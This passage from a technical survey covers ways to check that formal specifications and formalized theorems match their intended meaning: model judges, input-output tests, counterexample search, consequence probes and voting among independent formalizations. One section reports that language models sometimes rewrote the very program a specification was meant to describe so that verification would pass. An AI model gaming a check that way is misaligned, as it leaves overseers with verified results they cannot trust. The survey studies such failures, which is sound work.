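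Their data show no sign that a judge is especially lenient toward its own model's translations. The agent used GPT-5.2, which was also one of the judges. The expert confirmed 95.7% of the agent's accepted translations and the same percentage of Aristotle's, though both samples are small. Using a judge from another company offers limited protection because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

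Some shared mistakes can be detected without rereading the text. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formalization whose assumptions contradicted each other, although a model had judged it faithful from its back-translation. The developers now run a program that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

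A language model judge can't help when a text has two sensible readings, as "remove duplicates" does. It reads the same sentence as the formalizer and will probably interpret it the same way, even if the user meant the other reading.

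## Testing program specifications with examples

People who can't read a formal specification can usually tell what a program should return for a particular input. Such input–output pairs can test the specification before anyone has written the program. A faithful specification accepts every correct pair and rejects every wrong one.

To make wrong pairs, researchers usually take correct ones and alter the output, for example by adding 1 to a number, flipping "true" to "false" or dropping an element from a list. Two scores summarize the results:

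- acceptance score = (correct pairs that the specification accepts) / (all correct pairs tested)
- rejection score = (altered pairs that the specification rejects) / (all altered pairs tested)

A low acceptance score means the specification is too strict, and a low rejection score means it is too permissive. Papers often call the two scores soundness and completeness, though some use these words the other way round.

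Neither score means much alone, because a specification can get a perfect acceptance score by allowing every output, or a perfect rejection score by allowing none. Even together, the scores cover only the tested inputs. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, give the example of a program that finds the largest number in a list, with a postcondition that wrongly requires the result to be at least 0. The postcondition rejects −2, the correct answer for the list −5, −2, −10, but only a list of negative numbers can reveal this error.

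They also measured how often hand-written tests miss such errors. Twenty-four models wrote postconditions for 40 tasks, and the hand-written tests ran every branch of the correct programs. When the researchers added automatically generated tests, they found that 32 of Claude 3.7's postconditions that had passed (9.6%) were wrong. Tests can run every branch of a program without covering the cases that its specification gets wrong.

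### One wrong symbol in "common elements"

The specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which reviewers had labeled "strong", shows how the rejection score works. GPT-4 wrote it in Dafny, and it has two conditions:

1. For every x, if x is in the result, then x is in both lists.
2. No number occurs twice in the result.

In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) tested it on the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], whose common elements are 4 and 5.

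| Output | Is it correct? | Does the specification accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No, because 6 is not in the second list |
| 4 | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes |
| Empty list | No | Yes |

The specification accepted the correct outputs, but its rejection score was only 0.6 because the first condition uses `==>`, Dafny's "if … then". This keeps wrong numbers out of the result but doesn't require the right ones to be there. Replacing `==>` with `<==>`, "if and only if", fixes the problem. The specification then rejects the output 4, because 5 is in both lists but not in the result.

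The repaired specification still accepts 5, 4, which is fine because the task doesn't fix an order. Lahiri considered a stricter test that would require a specification to allow exactly one output for each input, but the repaired version would fail it.

At least two other specifications labeled "strong" were too permissive. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so 1,000 would be an acceptable answer for the list 1, 2, 3.

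### Checking specifications that a computer can't run

If the postcondition is ordinary code, such as a Python function, you can test it on an input-output pair by running it. Specifications in languages like Dafny can contain phrases such as "for every number", which a computer cannot always run. Lahiri therefore replaced the program with a single instruction that sets the result to the chosen output, and had Dafny's verifier try to prove that the specification holds for that input and output.

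If the proof succeeds, the specification accepts the pair. If it fails, either the specification rejects the pair or a proof exists but the verifier could not find it. Lahiri argues that a failure on an altered output is strong evidence of rejection when the verifier has just proved that the same specification accepts the correct output. The method could handle only 64 of 153 specifications. Some of the others failed because the tool misread the files, and some because the proofs were too hard. For instance, to confirm that 97 is prime, the verifier has to consider every number up to 96.

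When a language model writes the proofs, its failures can affect the results more than faults in the specifications do. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the proofs when they tested specifications for 164 programming tasks, with an average of 756 correct pairs and 10 wrong pairs per task. The best model's specification passed the first pair for 61% of the tasks and all the correct pairs for 28%. But specifications that experts had written and reviewed passed all the correct pairs for only 30% of the tasks, so the drop from 61% to 28% is probably due more to the model that wrote the proofs than to the specifications.

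Yang and colleagues found no specification that accepted all the correct pairs but also accepted a wrong one. They conclude that specifications that pass a wide range of tests are usually precise enough. The evidence for this is weak, because correct pairs can't show that a specification rejects anything. They also counted a wrong pair as accepted only if a model guessed that the specification accepted it and then proved that guess, so they could easily have missed some.

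### Separate scores for preconditions and postconditions

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) reduces this ambiguity by attempting two proofs for each pair, one that the specification accepts the pair and one that it rejects the pair. If neither proof succeeds, it leaves the pair out of the score.

They also test preconditions. Their main example is `changeCase`, a Java program that turns lowercase letters into uppercase and the reverse, and returns all other characters unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it:

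- **Precondition:** the character lies between "A" and "z" in the computer's character order.
- **Postcondition:** if the character is a lowercase letter, the result is an uppercase letter.

The program meets this specification, so the verifier accepts it. But the postcondition allows "a" to become "Q" and "B" to become anything. The precondition excludes characters such as "+" and "~", so the specification guarantees nothing about them, although the program handles them correctly. To fix the specification, someone has to rule out wrong results in the postcondition and allow more characters in the precondition.

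A single score can't show that these two changes are needed. *FormalBench*, the benchmark from *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), measures completeness by making small changes to the program and counting how often verification then fails. The `changeCase` specification scores 0.36, and removing the faulty precondition raises this only to 0.39. Spec-Harness instead reports four scores. The last column gives the expected scores for `changeCase` if the tests include characters like "+".

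| Score | What it measures | Meaning of a low score | `changeCase` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Share of correct pairs accepted | The postcondition is too strict | 1 |
| Postcondition completeness | Share of altered outputs rejected | The postcondition is too permissive | Below 1 |
| Precondition correctness | Share of valid inputs admitted | The precondition excludes too much | Below 1 |
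| Precondition completeness | Share of inputs excluded among those that make the program fail | The precondition excludes too little | Undefined, because no character makes it fail |

The separate scores are easier to act on but not always more accurate. Two PhD students rated 100 specifications. On the 55 for which both measures were available, the FormalBench score correlated more strongly with their completeness ratings than Spec-Harness did (0.72 versus 0.45). However, a postcondition ruled out the faulty behavior for only 27% of the faults counted as detected under FormalBench. Most of the other detections were timeouts or unrelated verification failures.

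### How much verified specifications leave out

Misu and colleagues applied Spec-Harness to 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Six language models and two older tools had written them for existing Java programs. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those were just the original program with no specification added. In another 5.6%, a model had changed the program, usually by rewriting the code that the specification was supposed to describe.

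Only 35.6% of the verified specifications both accepted at least three-quarters of the correct pairs and rejected at least three-quarters of the altered outputs. Specifications without a postcondition or with a changed program automatically scored zero. If those were excluded, the share would still be just under half.

Houdini, a tool that predates language models, had the highest verification rate but did worst on this measure. It fills in templates and removes every condition that the verifier disproves. On one benchmark, it produced verified specifications for 94% of the tasks, but specifications that also passed both postcondition tests for only 2%. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini keeps preconditions that contradict each other. In 91% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input in the tests, which makes these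 specifications essentially vacuous.

### Giving the scores to coding agents

Most of the six language models were from 2025 or earlier, but newer coding agents had similar problems. Misu and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also tested OpenAI's Codex and their own agent, VeriAct, both with GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent wrote specifications for 120 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once with only a verifier and once with both a verifier and the four scores. The final scoring used tests that the agents had not seen. In the table, a "good" specification is one that verifies and scores at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures.

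| Agent | Benchmark | Good, without → with scores | Verified, without → with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SpecGenBench | 52% → 62% | 86% → 74% |
| Claude Code | FormalBench | 23% → 28% | 68% → 45% |
| Codex | SpecGenBench | 60% → 75% | 88% → 88% |
| Codex | FormalBench | 25% → 41% | 74% → 69% |
| VeriAct | SpecGenBench | 57% → 63% | 90% → 88% |
| VeriAct | FormalBench | 25% → 28% | 87% → 68% |

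The share of good specifications rose in all six comparisons, but only the improvements of 10 points or more were statistically significant. Claude Code and VeriAct also verified fewer specifications when they had the scores, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and each agent had only ten tool calls per task. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that met the target scores but did not verify. Verifying fewer specifications isn't necessarily worse, since many of those verified without the scores placed few constraints on the program's behavior.

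### Asking users where programs disagree

Spec-Harness gets its correct outputs by running a reference program. TiCoder, the system that shows test cases to users, gets them from the person who made the request, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test is an input with a proposed output.
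2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It scores each test by min(p, f) / max(p, f), where p is the number of programs that pass it and f the number that fail. The score is 1 if the test splits the programs evenly and 0 if they all get the same result.
4. It shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether the output is right.
5. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer and then asks about another test.

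In an example from Lahiri, the user wants a program that finds the elements two lists share. TiCoder shows the user a test in which the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. If six of ten programs return 2, 2 and four don't, the test scores 4/6, or about 0.67. An even split would be better because either answer would eliminate half of the programs.

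Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, more than half of them PhD students. For each of three tasks, participants decided which of five AI-written programs, if any, was correct. They did one task without TiCoder, one with yes-or-no questions, and one in which they supplied the outputs themselves. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% with yes-or-no questions. They also reported less mental effort, and the time they took did not differ significantly.

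When participants supplied the outputs themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it. Half of those who had to supply the output answered 3. Such a mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it.

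The study was small, and the researchers had chosen the tests so that correct answers always eliminated one or two of the five programs. Part of the benefit may come from having fewer programs to inspect. In a larger simulation, a reference program answered the questions without errors. On one benchmark, a version of GPT-4 ranked a correct program first for 67% of tasks without the questions and 84% after five yes-or-no questions. Real users make mistakes, so they would probably benefit less.

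TiCoder is also unlikely to show the user a test that reveals a misreading shared by all the candidate programs. If every candidate for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, any such test scores 0 and so gets the lowest priority.

### Who supplies the right answers?

All these methods depend on outputs that somebody or something has judged correct. If the language model that wrote the specification also supplies these outputs, it may repeat any misreading of the request in its tests. One task from Prasetya and colleagues was to find the string with the longest "stutter", meaning a run of the same letter. The postconditions from two of the strongest models also counted runs of digits, such as "11". Hand-written tests caught this mistake, but the same models would probably have repeated it in their own tests.

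*Coding Triangle* (2025) separates choosing test inputs from supplying the expected outputs. When models chose the inputs but correct programs supplied the outputs, the models' own programs scored up to 5% higher than on the official tests. When the models supplied the outputs too, their programs scored up to 40% higher. Models therefore seem much better at choosing test inputs than at producing the correct outputs.

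Seeing a faulty program makes a model's tests worse. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written, favoring faults that were hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty program, in the same session, detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written from the task description alone detected more, but still only about 25%. Giving the model the description along with the program barely helped compared with the program alone, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help much either. The study didn't cover specifications, but it seems sensible to have a model write the examples in a separate session, before it has seen any program or specification.

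A faithful specification can also fail a test because the test is wrong, which may make the specification look too strict. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests written by language models. Of these, 28 required behavior that the description had not requested, and 15 were based on a misunderstanding of what the program was supposed to do.

Taking the outputs from existing code causes a similar problem, because the tests then record the code's bugs. Suppose a program for finding the largest number in a list starts its search at 0, so it returns 0 for the list −5, −2, −10. A faithful postcondition rejects this input and output and gets a lower acceptance score. Recorded outputs are the right standard when the goal is to preserve what a program does, for example when translating it into another language. Otherwise, a high score on them shows only that the specification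 describes the program, which may not do what the user wants.

Tests can contain human errors too. Lahiri's acceptance test flagged a few correct specifications because researchers had made mistakes when copying the tests, such as giving 25 as the cube of 5. So when a specification and a test disagree, someone has to check both.

Another weakness is that the altered outputs may not resemble the mistakes programs make. In the "common elements" test, the researcher's tool altered the correct list by inserting a number or dropping one. The faulty specification rejects every list with an inserted number and accepts every list with a missing one. Its score of 0.6 therefore depends on the mix of alterations, and would have been 1 with only insertions and 0 with only deletions.

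Yang and colleagues instead get more realistic wrong outputs by altering a correct program, for example by replacing a plus with a minus or having a model insert a subtle bug. These mistakes are still invented, so the outputs that users reject in TiCoder could be a better source. When some AI-written programs pass a rejected test and others fail it, the ones that pass actually produced the rejected output.

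## Probing mathematical statements with counterexamples and consequences

Most theorems have no outputs to compare with a user's expectations, but people can still check a formal statement without a trusted formalization. If the statement is about every number, they can check what it implies for particular numbers. They can also try to disprove it, look for an object that meets its assumptions, or check that it has the consequences the intended theorem should have.

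### Trying small cases

Suppose someone formalizes the school identity (x − y)² = x² − 2xy + y² for all natural numbers x and y. The statement compiles and looks right, but Lean sets 3 − 5 to 0. A few small cases are enough to expose the problem:

| x | y | Left side in Lean | Right side in Lean | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 4 |
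| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

For 3 and 5, the left side is 0² = 0. On the right, Lean first computes 9 − 30, which gives 0, and then adds 25. Assuming that y is at most x isn't enough to fix this, because in the last row 9 − 12 also gives 0. The variables need to be integers instead of natural numbers.

This kind of test works because the formal statement is false. Karazoupis's altered Goldbach conjecture is true from 6 upward, so the test would not expose it unless the tester also looked at the primes that satisfy it, such as 3 and 3 for 100.

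The published version of Erdős problem 728 had a similar weakness. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Both a and b must exceed a given fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. If a and b both equal n, the two products are the same, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is enough once n is large. The published version omitted an upper bound on a + b that would have ruled this solution out.

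Small cases are most useful when a computer can evaluate the statement. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences. It describes the risk of misstating these conjectures as relatively low because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations.

For identities between functions, *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a program that picks sample points and computes both sides. It flagged 76 statements in the dataset from Zhang and colleagues. The dataset already labeled 35 of them incorrect, and expert review found that the other 41 were defective too, mostly because the source text was wrong. One of these claims that for a function f that is smooth in the complex sense near the unit disk, with f(0) not 0, a single constant C satisfies

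|1 − (the first m + 1 terms of the Taylor series of f, divided by f(0))| ≤ C·|z|^(m+1)

for every m and every z in the disk. With f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, this becomes |z| ≤ C·|z|². At z = 0.01 it requires C to be at least 100, at z = 0.001 at least 1,000, and so on without limit. The Lean version was an accurate translation of this false claim, and every model judge in the comparison accepted it.

Sampling will probably miss the failure if an identity fails only at isolated points. It also can't reveal that the formal statement covers a smaller range than the original.

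### Searching for counterexamples automatically

The proof assistant Isabelle has had tools that search for counterexamples since around 2010. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes two of them. Nitpick translates a statement into simpler logic and has a solver look for a small, finite counterexample, while Quickcheck tries random values. Lean's richer type system makes such tools harder to build, but a tool called Chako connects Lean to a program that searches for counterexamples.

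Ammanamanchi and colleagues also wrote checkers for common Lean pitfalls. When a checker finds x − y on natural numbers, it tries to prove from the assumptions that y is at most x, and warns if it can't. In the school identity with the added assumption, it would accept x − y but warn about x² − 2xy.

The checkers gave 4,833 warnings on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which together contain about 10,000 problems, including duplicates. Only 398 of the warnings came with a machine-checked proof of a defect. Half of these concerned a single benchmark that used axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and 79 were counterexamples. Most of the other warnings only mark places where a person should look.

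An AI prover can also try to prove that a statement is false. *Ax-Prover* (2025) gives the example of a formal statement that four different primes add up to 190. The statement required each prime to be one of the digits 1 to 7 or 9, so the primes had to be 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17. Ax-Prover, the system the paper describes, proved that the sum is not 190 under these assumptions. The original problem was presumably about two-digit primes that together use each of those digits once, such as 29, 41, 53 and 67, which do add up to 190.

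That is a disproof only because 2, 3, 5 and 7 meet the assumptions. If nothing met them, Lean would accept a proof that the sum is 190 and also a proof that it is not. *h1* (2026) therefore instructs its prover to prefer a disproof that negates the entire theorem, including its assumptions. Proving this negation requires showing that some case meets the assumptions and violates the conclusion. The instructions also forbid switching to a disproof just because a proof seems hard.

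A failed proof attempt is much weaker evidence than a disproof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective benchmark problems by hand and gave both versions to two small provers. Neither prover solved any of the defective versions, but one solved only 3 of the corrected versions and the other only 2. Their failures alone could not distinguish false statements from hard ones.

### Checking that the assumptions can hold together

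The surest way to show that a theorem isn't vacuous is to find an example that meets all of its assumptions. If the assumptions contradict each other, trying to find one often reveals it. An early formalization in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, was meant to state that N is the shortest period of a repeating sequence. It required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is a natural number, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so no sequence meets this condition when N is positive.

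Some empty statements are easy to find by their form. *Lean-GAP* (2026), which presents a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists eleven suspicious patterns. They include theorems whose conclusion is `True`, claims that "there is an x" with no condition on x, and files that define the central concept as `True`. The last is harder to spot because the theorem itself may look fine.

Contradictions between specific mathematical conditions are even harder to detect. The vacuous statement in *Beyond LLM Judge* that a model had judged faithful concerns the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function from optics. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by their distance from the origin. The Lean version assumes that all these zeros can be listed in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because the real parts get arbitrarily close to 0, so whichever zero comes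 first, another has a smaller real part. The vacuity check caught the contradiction because the proof still worked after the conclusion was replaced with an arbitrary one. Every other method in the comparison accepted the statement.

That check works only on a finished proof that uses the contradiction. Without one, the program can only test whether a simple tactic proves the statement at once, but such tactics also prove many legitimate statements. In the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, this test flagged 11 statements labeled correct, and 10 were false alarms.

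The complete system combines these checks with model judges. On 471 statements about special functions, 4.8% of the statements it accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 judging alone. But it also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5.

### Deriving expected consequences

A definition can be wrong without making any theorem obviously false. *Formal Conjectures* therefore encourages contributors to prove simple facts that should follow from each new definition. The collection has 2,144 such test statements, and 98% of them have proofs.

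One faulty definition from the collection shows how these tests help. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements you can reach in n steps is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The formal definition required this for every natural number n, including 0. In 0 steps you reach one element, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. So d had to be 0, which meant the number of reachable elements could never exceed C. Pairs of integers under addition should have polynomial growth, but anyone who tried to prove this from the formal definition would have failed. The corrected definition requires the bound only for positive n.

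Mohammad and Sheikh's workshop paper automates the idea for whole theorems. Their method, Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, compares what a formal statement implies, and what implies it, with what they expect from the English text. It works as follows:

1. Fixed rules alter the English statement to create wrong versions. They swap quantifiers, drop an assumption, weaken the conclusion or change the type of an object.
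2. A language model writes probes, which are statements that should follow from the original but not from a wrong version, or the reverse.
3. A model translates the probes into Lean, and the system discards any that don't compile.
4. For each probe, Lean tries for up to 30 seconds to derive the probe from the candidate formalization, or the candidate from the probe.
5. The score is the weighted share of results that match the predictions. The system accepts a candidate at 0.93 or above, rejects it below 0.78, and sends anything in between to a person.

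To test a formal statement of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, one can check whether it implies the same claim about the empty set. That claim is false, so it should not follow from the formal statement. If the formalizer forgot to require a nonempty set, Lean can derive the false claim immediately.

On the 2,183 test pairs, the method caught 89.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful statements. It caught over 90% of the swapped quantifiers, dropped assumptions and weakened conclusions, but only 66% of the wrong types. These results are probably too optimistic, because the researchers created the test errors with the same four kinds of alteration that the probes target. Their breakdown of the pairs by subject adds up to only 2,132. A better test used 384 model-written formalizations that two experts had labeled. On a scale where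 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the method's agreement with the experts was 0.77, while a model judge's was 0.58. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.81.

### What the guarantee assumes

Mohammad and Sheikh also prove that enough probes will almost certainly catch an error. If each probe exposes the error with probability α, independently of the others, then all k probes miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵏ. They estimate α at 0.31 for wrong types, so if eight of their 32 probes target that type of error, all eight miss it with probability 0.69⁸, or about 5%. In the experiment, the method missed 34% of these errors. The probes are probably far from independent, because similar probes are likely to miss the same errors. The theorem also assumes that one mismatch is enough to catch an error, whereas 32 equally weighted probes with two mismatches still score 0.94, which is enough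 for acceptance.

The theorem also assumes that Lean finds every required proof. To allow for failures, Mohammad and Sheikh subtract the failure rate times the number of probes from the guaranteed probability. With their own figures of a 7% failure rate and 32 probes, they would subtract 2.24 from a number that can't exceed 1, which leaves no guarantee.

A more basic problem, which SemantEq was designed to avoid, is that a strong enough prover can derive any true statement from any other. With such a prover, all true statements would have the same fingerprint, including the trivial version of the maximum theorem with its quantifiers swapped. Better provers would therefore help the method catch false statements but make it more likely to miss true, irrelevant ones.

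One example in the paper also shows why a simple search for counterexamples is worth running first. The original statement is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. In other words, if a structure-preserving map sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The formalization used monoids, which are like groups but need not have inverses. If both groups become monoids, the statement is false. For example, a map from the natural numbers under addition to the monoid {0, 1}, where 1 + 1 = 1, can send 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. Only 0 goes to 0, but 1 and 2 both go to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change to monoids as harmless-looking and impossible for any probe to detect, but a search for counterexamples could detect it.

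### When a proof is evidence for the statement

Buzzard argues on Xena that the proof found by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's formal statement correctly expresses the classification of finite simple groups. A proof rules out every error that would make the statement false, and most of the obvious errors in formalizing this theorem would do that.

According to nLab's *classification of finite simple groups*, every finite simple group has prime order, is an alternating group Aₙ with n at least 5, is a group of Lie type, or is one of 26 sporadic groups. An early formal version in van Doorn's slides, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019), likewise states that if a group is finite and simple, then it belongs to one of several families. The effect of an error depends on whether it makes the list too short or too long.

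| Error | Effect on the theorem | Can it still have a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The list omits a sporadic group | False | No |
| The definition of a sporadic group describes a different group | False, because the real one is missing | No |
| The alternating groups start at n = 4 | True, but A₄ is not simple | Yes |
| "Lie type" covers every finite simple group | True and trivial | Yes |
| "Simple" covers too few groups | True, but weaker | Yes |

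A proof helps most with the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are long and easy to get wrong. A typical mistake there would define some other group and leave the real one off the list. A proof that every listed group is simple would also rule out the error with A₄, but not the one with "Lie type". Somebody still has to read the general definitions, but there are far fewer of these than definitions of individual groups. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2024), Johan Commelin, who works on Lean, wanted people to write the whole statement by hand even if AI did the proofs.

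The difficulty of the proof is also evidence of whether the formal statement is right. The original argument fills about 500 journal articles, so a formal proof of a few pages would suggest that some definition had made the theorem trivial. Open problems such as the Hodge conjecture have no known proof to use for this comparison.

Buzzard's reasoning is much weaker when an AI system writes the statement and then proves it. The GitHub user igorrivin (2026) reports in *From 67% to 97%* that Harmonic's Aristotle produced verified proofs for 97.6% of 823 analysis problems, but that only 67.3% of the formal statements were right. At least 93% of the wrong statements must therefore have had proofs. Even if every correct statement had a proof, learning that a statement had been proved would have raised the chance that it was right only from 67% to 69%.

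*Formal Conjectures* audited 100 statements and found 14 unfaithful. Of these, 4 were impossible to prove, 3 were weaker than intended, and 7 differed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems. A proof of the formal statement would have ruled out only the first kind of error.

Mohammad and Sheikh flagged every statement that Lean couldn't prove in the time allowed. This caught 62% of the dropped assumptions but only 33% of the weakened conclusions. Weakening the conclusion of a true theorem can't make the theorem false, so the 33% must have come from failures of the proof search.

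### Misstated problems that AI provers settled

An unexpectedly easy proof can reveal a bad statement if somebody looks into it. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly use AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, to try to prove and disprove the collection's statements. When they inspect the results by hand, they mainly find misstated problems.

AlphaProof exposed an error in a draft formalization of Erdős problem 918, which is about coloring infinite graphs so that vertices joined by an edge get different colors. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colors, although ℵ₀ colors are enough for any ℵ₁ of its vertices. (ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes, in increasing order.) The draft required every set of ℵ₁ vertices to need exactly ℵ₀ colors. No such graph exists. If ℵ₀ colors are enough for ℵ₁ vertices, then ℵ₁ of those vertices must share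 a color. No edge joins any two of them, so that set needs only one color. AlphaProof's trivial solution helped the maintainers trace the error to a 1969 paper by Erdős, which leaves out "at most" from the condition "at most ℵ₀" in a 1968 paper by Erdős and Hajnal.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace Aristotle's trivial proof of problem 480 to one wrong letter in the formal statement, which required m, rather than n, to be nonzero. They also credit Aristotle with revealing a missing assumption in problem 56.

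Problem 124 is less clear-cut. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it a misformalization that went unnoticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The easier version that Aristotle solved had appeared in two of Erdős's problem collections in 1997, so the formal statement matched a published question. In the discussion that Nguyễn started, Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version but written it down wrong. No automatic check could have settled which version Erdős meant. Bloom noticed the difference between the two versions because he knew the original papers.

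Buzzard had pointed out early in that discussion that the proof was very short, which is unusual for an interesting open problem. Another participant, James Hanson, objected that nobody can rule out even a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Short proofs will also become a less useful warning as AI systems solve more open problems that are easier than people thought. A statement only slightly weaker than intended may still need a long, difficult proof, which would give nobody a reason to recheck the statement.

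## Comparing independent formalizations

A slightly wrong formal statement is easier to notice next to another formalization of the same text. Several models, or one model sampled several times, can formalize the text separately, and a solver can group the results that have the same meaning. If many results are in the same group, that group is presumably right. This method requires no trusted formalization, test cases or finished proof. But agreement is good evidence only if different formalizers tend to make different mistakes.

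### What independence is worth

Suppose two formalizers each misread 20% of texts. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of texts and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Suppose each text has ten possible wrong meanings, all equally likely. Two wrong formalizations then match one time in ten, so the formalizers agree on a wrong meaning for 0.4% of texts. In total they agree on 64.4% of texts, and only about 0.6% of those agreements are wrong.

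Now suppose that both formalizers are right in 75% of cases and share the same misreading in 15%. In the other 10%, one is right and the other wrong, with each wrong half the time, so each still has an error rate of 20%. They agree in 90% of cases, and about 17% of those agreements (15/90) are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 20% error rate of either formalizer alone.

More generally, let r be the share of cases in which both formalizations are right, b the share in which both are wrong, and q the chance that two wrong formalizations have the same meaning. The share of agreements that are wrong is then bq / (r + bq). Correlated errors raise b when the formalizers fail on the same texts, and raise q when they choose the same wrong meaning. The rate of agreement doesn't reveal either problem, and the second pair would look more reliable than the first because it agrees more often.

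### Programs that fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The argument for this method assumed that the teams' errors were independent. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran every program on a million more.

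Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If errors were independent, we would expect only about 127 tests with more than one failure, given the programs' individual failure rates.

About half the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Some parts of the problem were hard. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result after rounding.

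Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using various models and three programming languages. They counted 429 joint failures where 115 were expected, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures in a million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131.

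In a larger experiment, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 precisely described programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if errors were independent. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

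### The same wrong answer

These experiments mainly measured how often programs fail on the same input. Multiple-choice tests also show how often models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

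The more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors tended to be, even if they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Choosing models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

Voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

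A formal specification can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so these rates probably overstate the problem for formalization. Dai and colleagues measured q directly, using pairs of specifications that the same model wrote for the same programming task. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were equivalent about 25% of the time on simple tasks and 10% on harder ones. But even a fairly low q matters if most formalizations are wrong. If both are right in 20% of cases and both are wrong in 60%, a q of 25% means that 43% of the agreements are between wrong formalizations.

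### When the most common answer is wrong

Dai and colleagues had the model Qwen3.6-Flash write 30 formalizations of HumanEval/135, the task of finding the last drop in a list of numbers. The most common meaning, shared by eight specifications, was too permissive because it also accepts −1 for every list. Only five specifications were correct, so a vote picks the wrong meaning. Taking more samples would probably only make the wrong result look more certain.

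Their solution is to have the model formalize the task in two artificial languages, which a program builds for that task:

1. The model writes ten formalizations in ordinary logic, called seeds. Some or all of them may be wrong.
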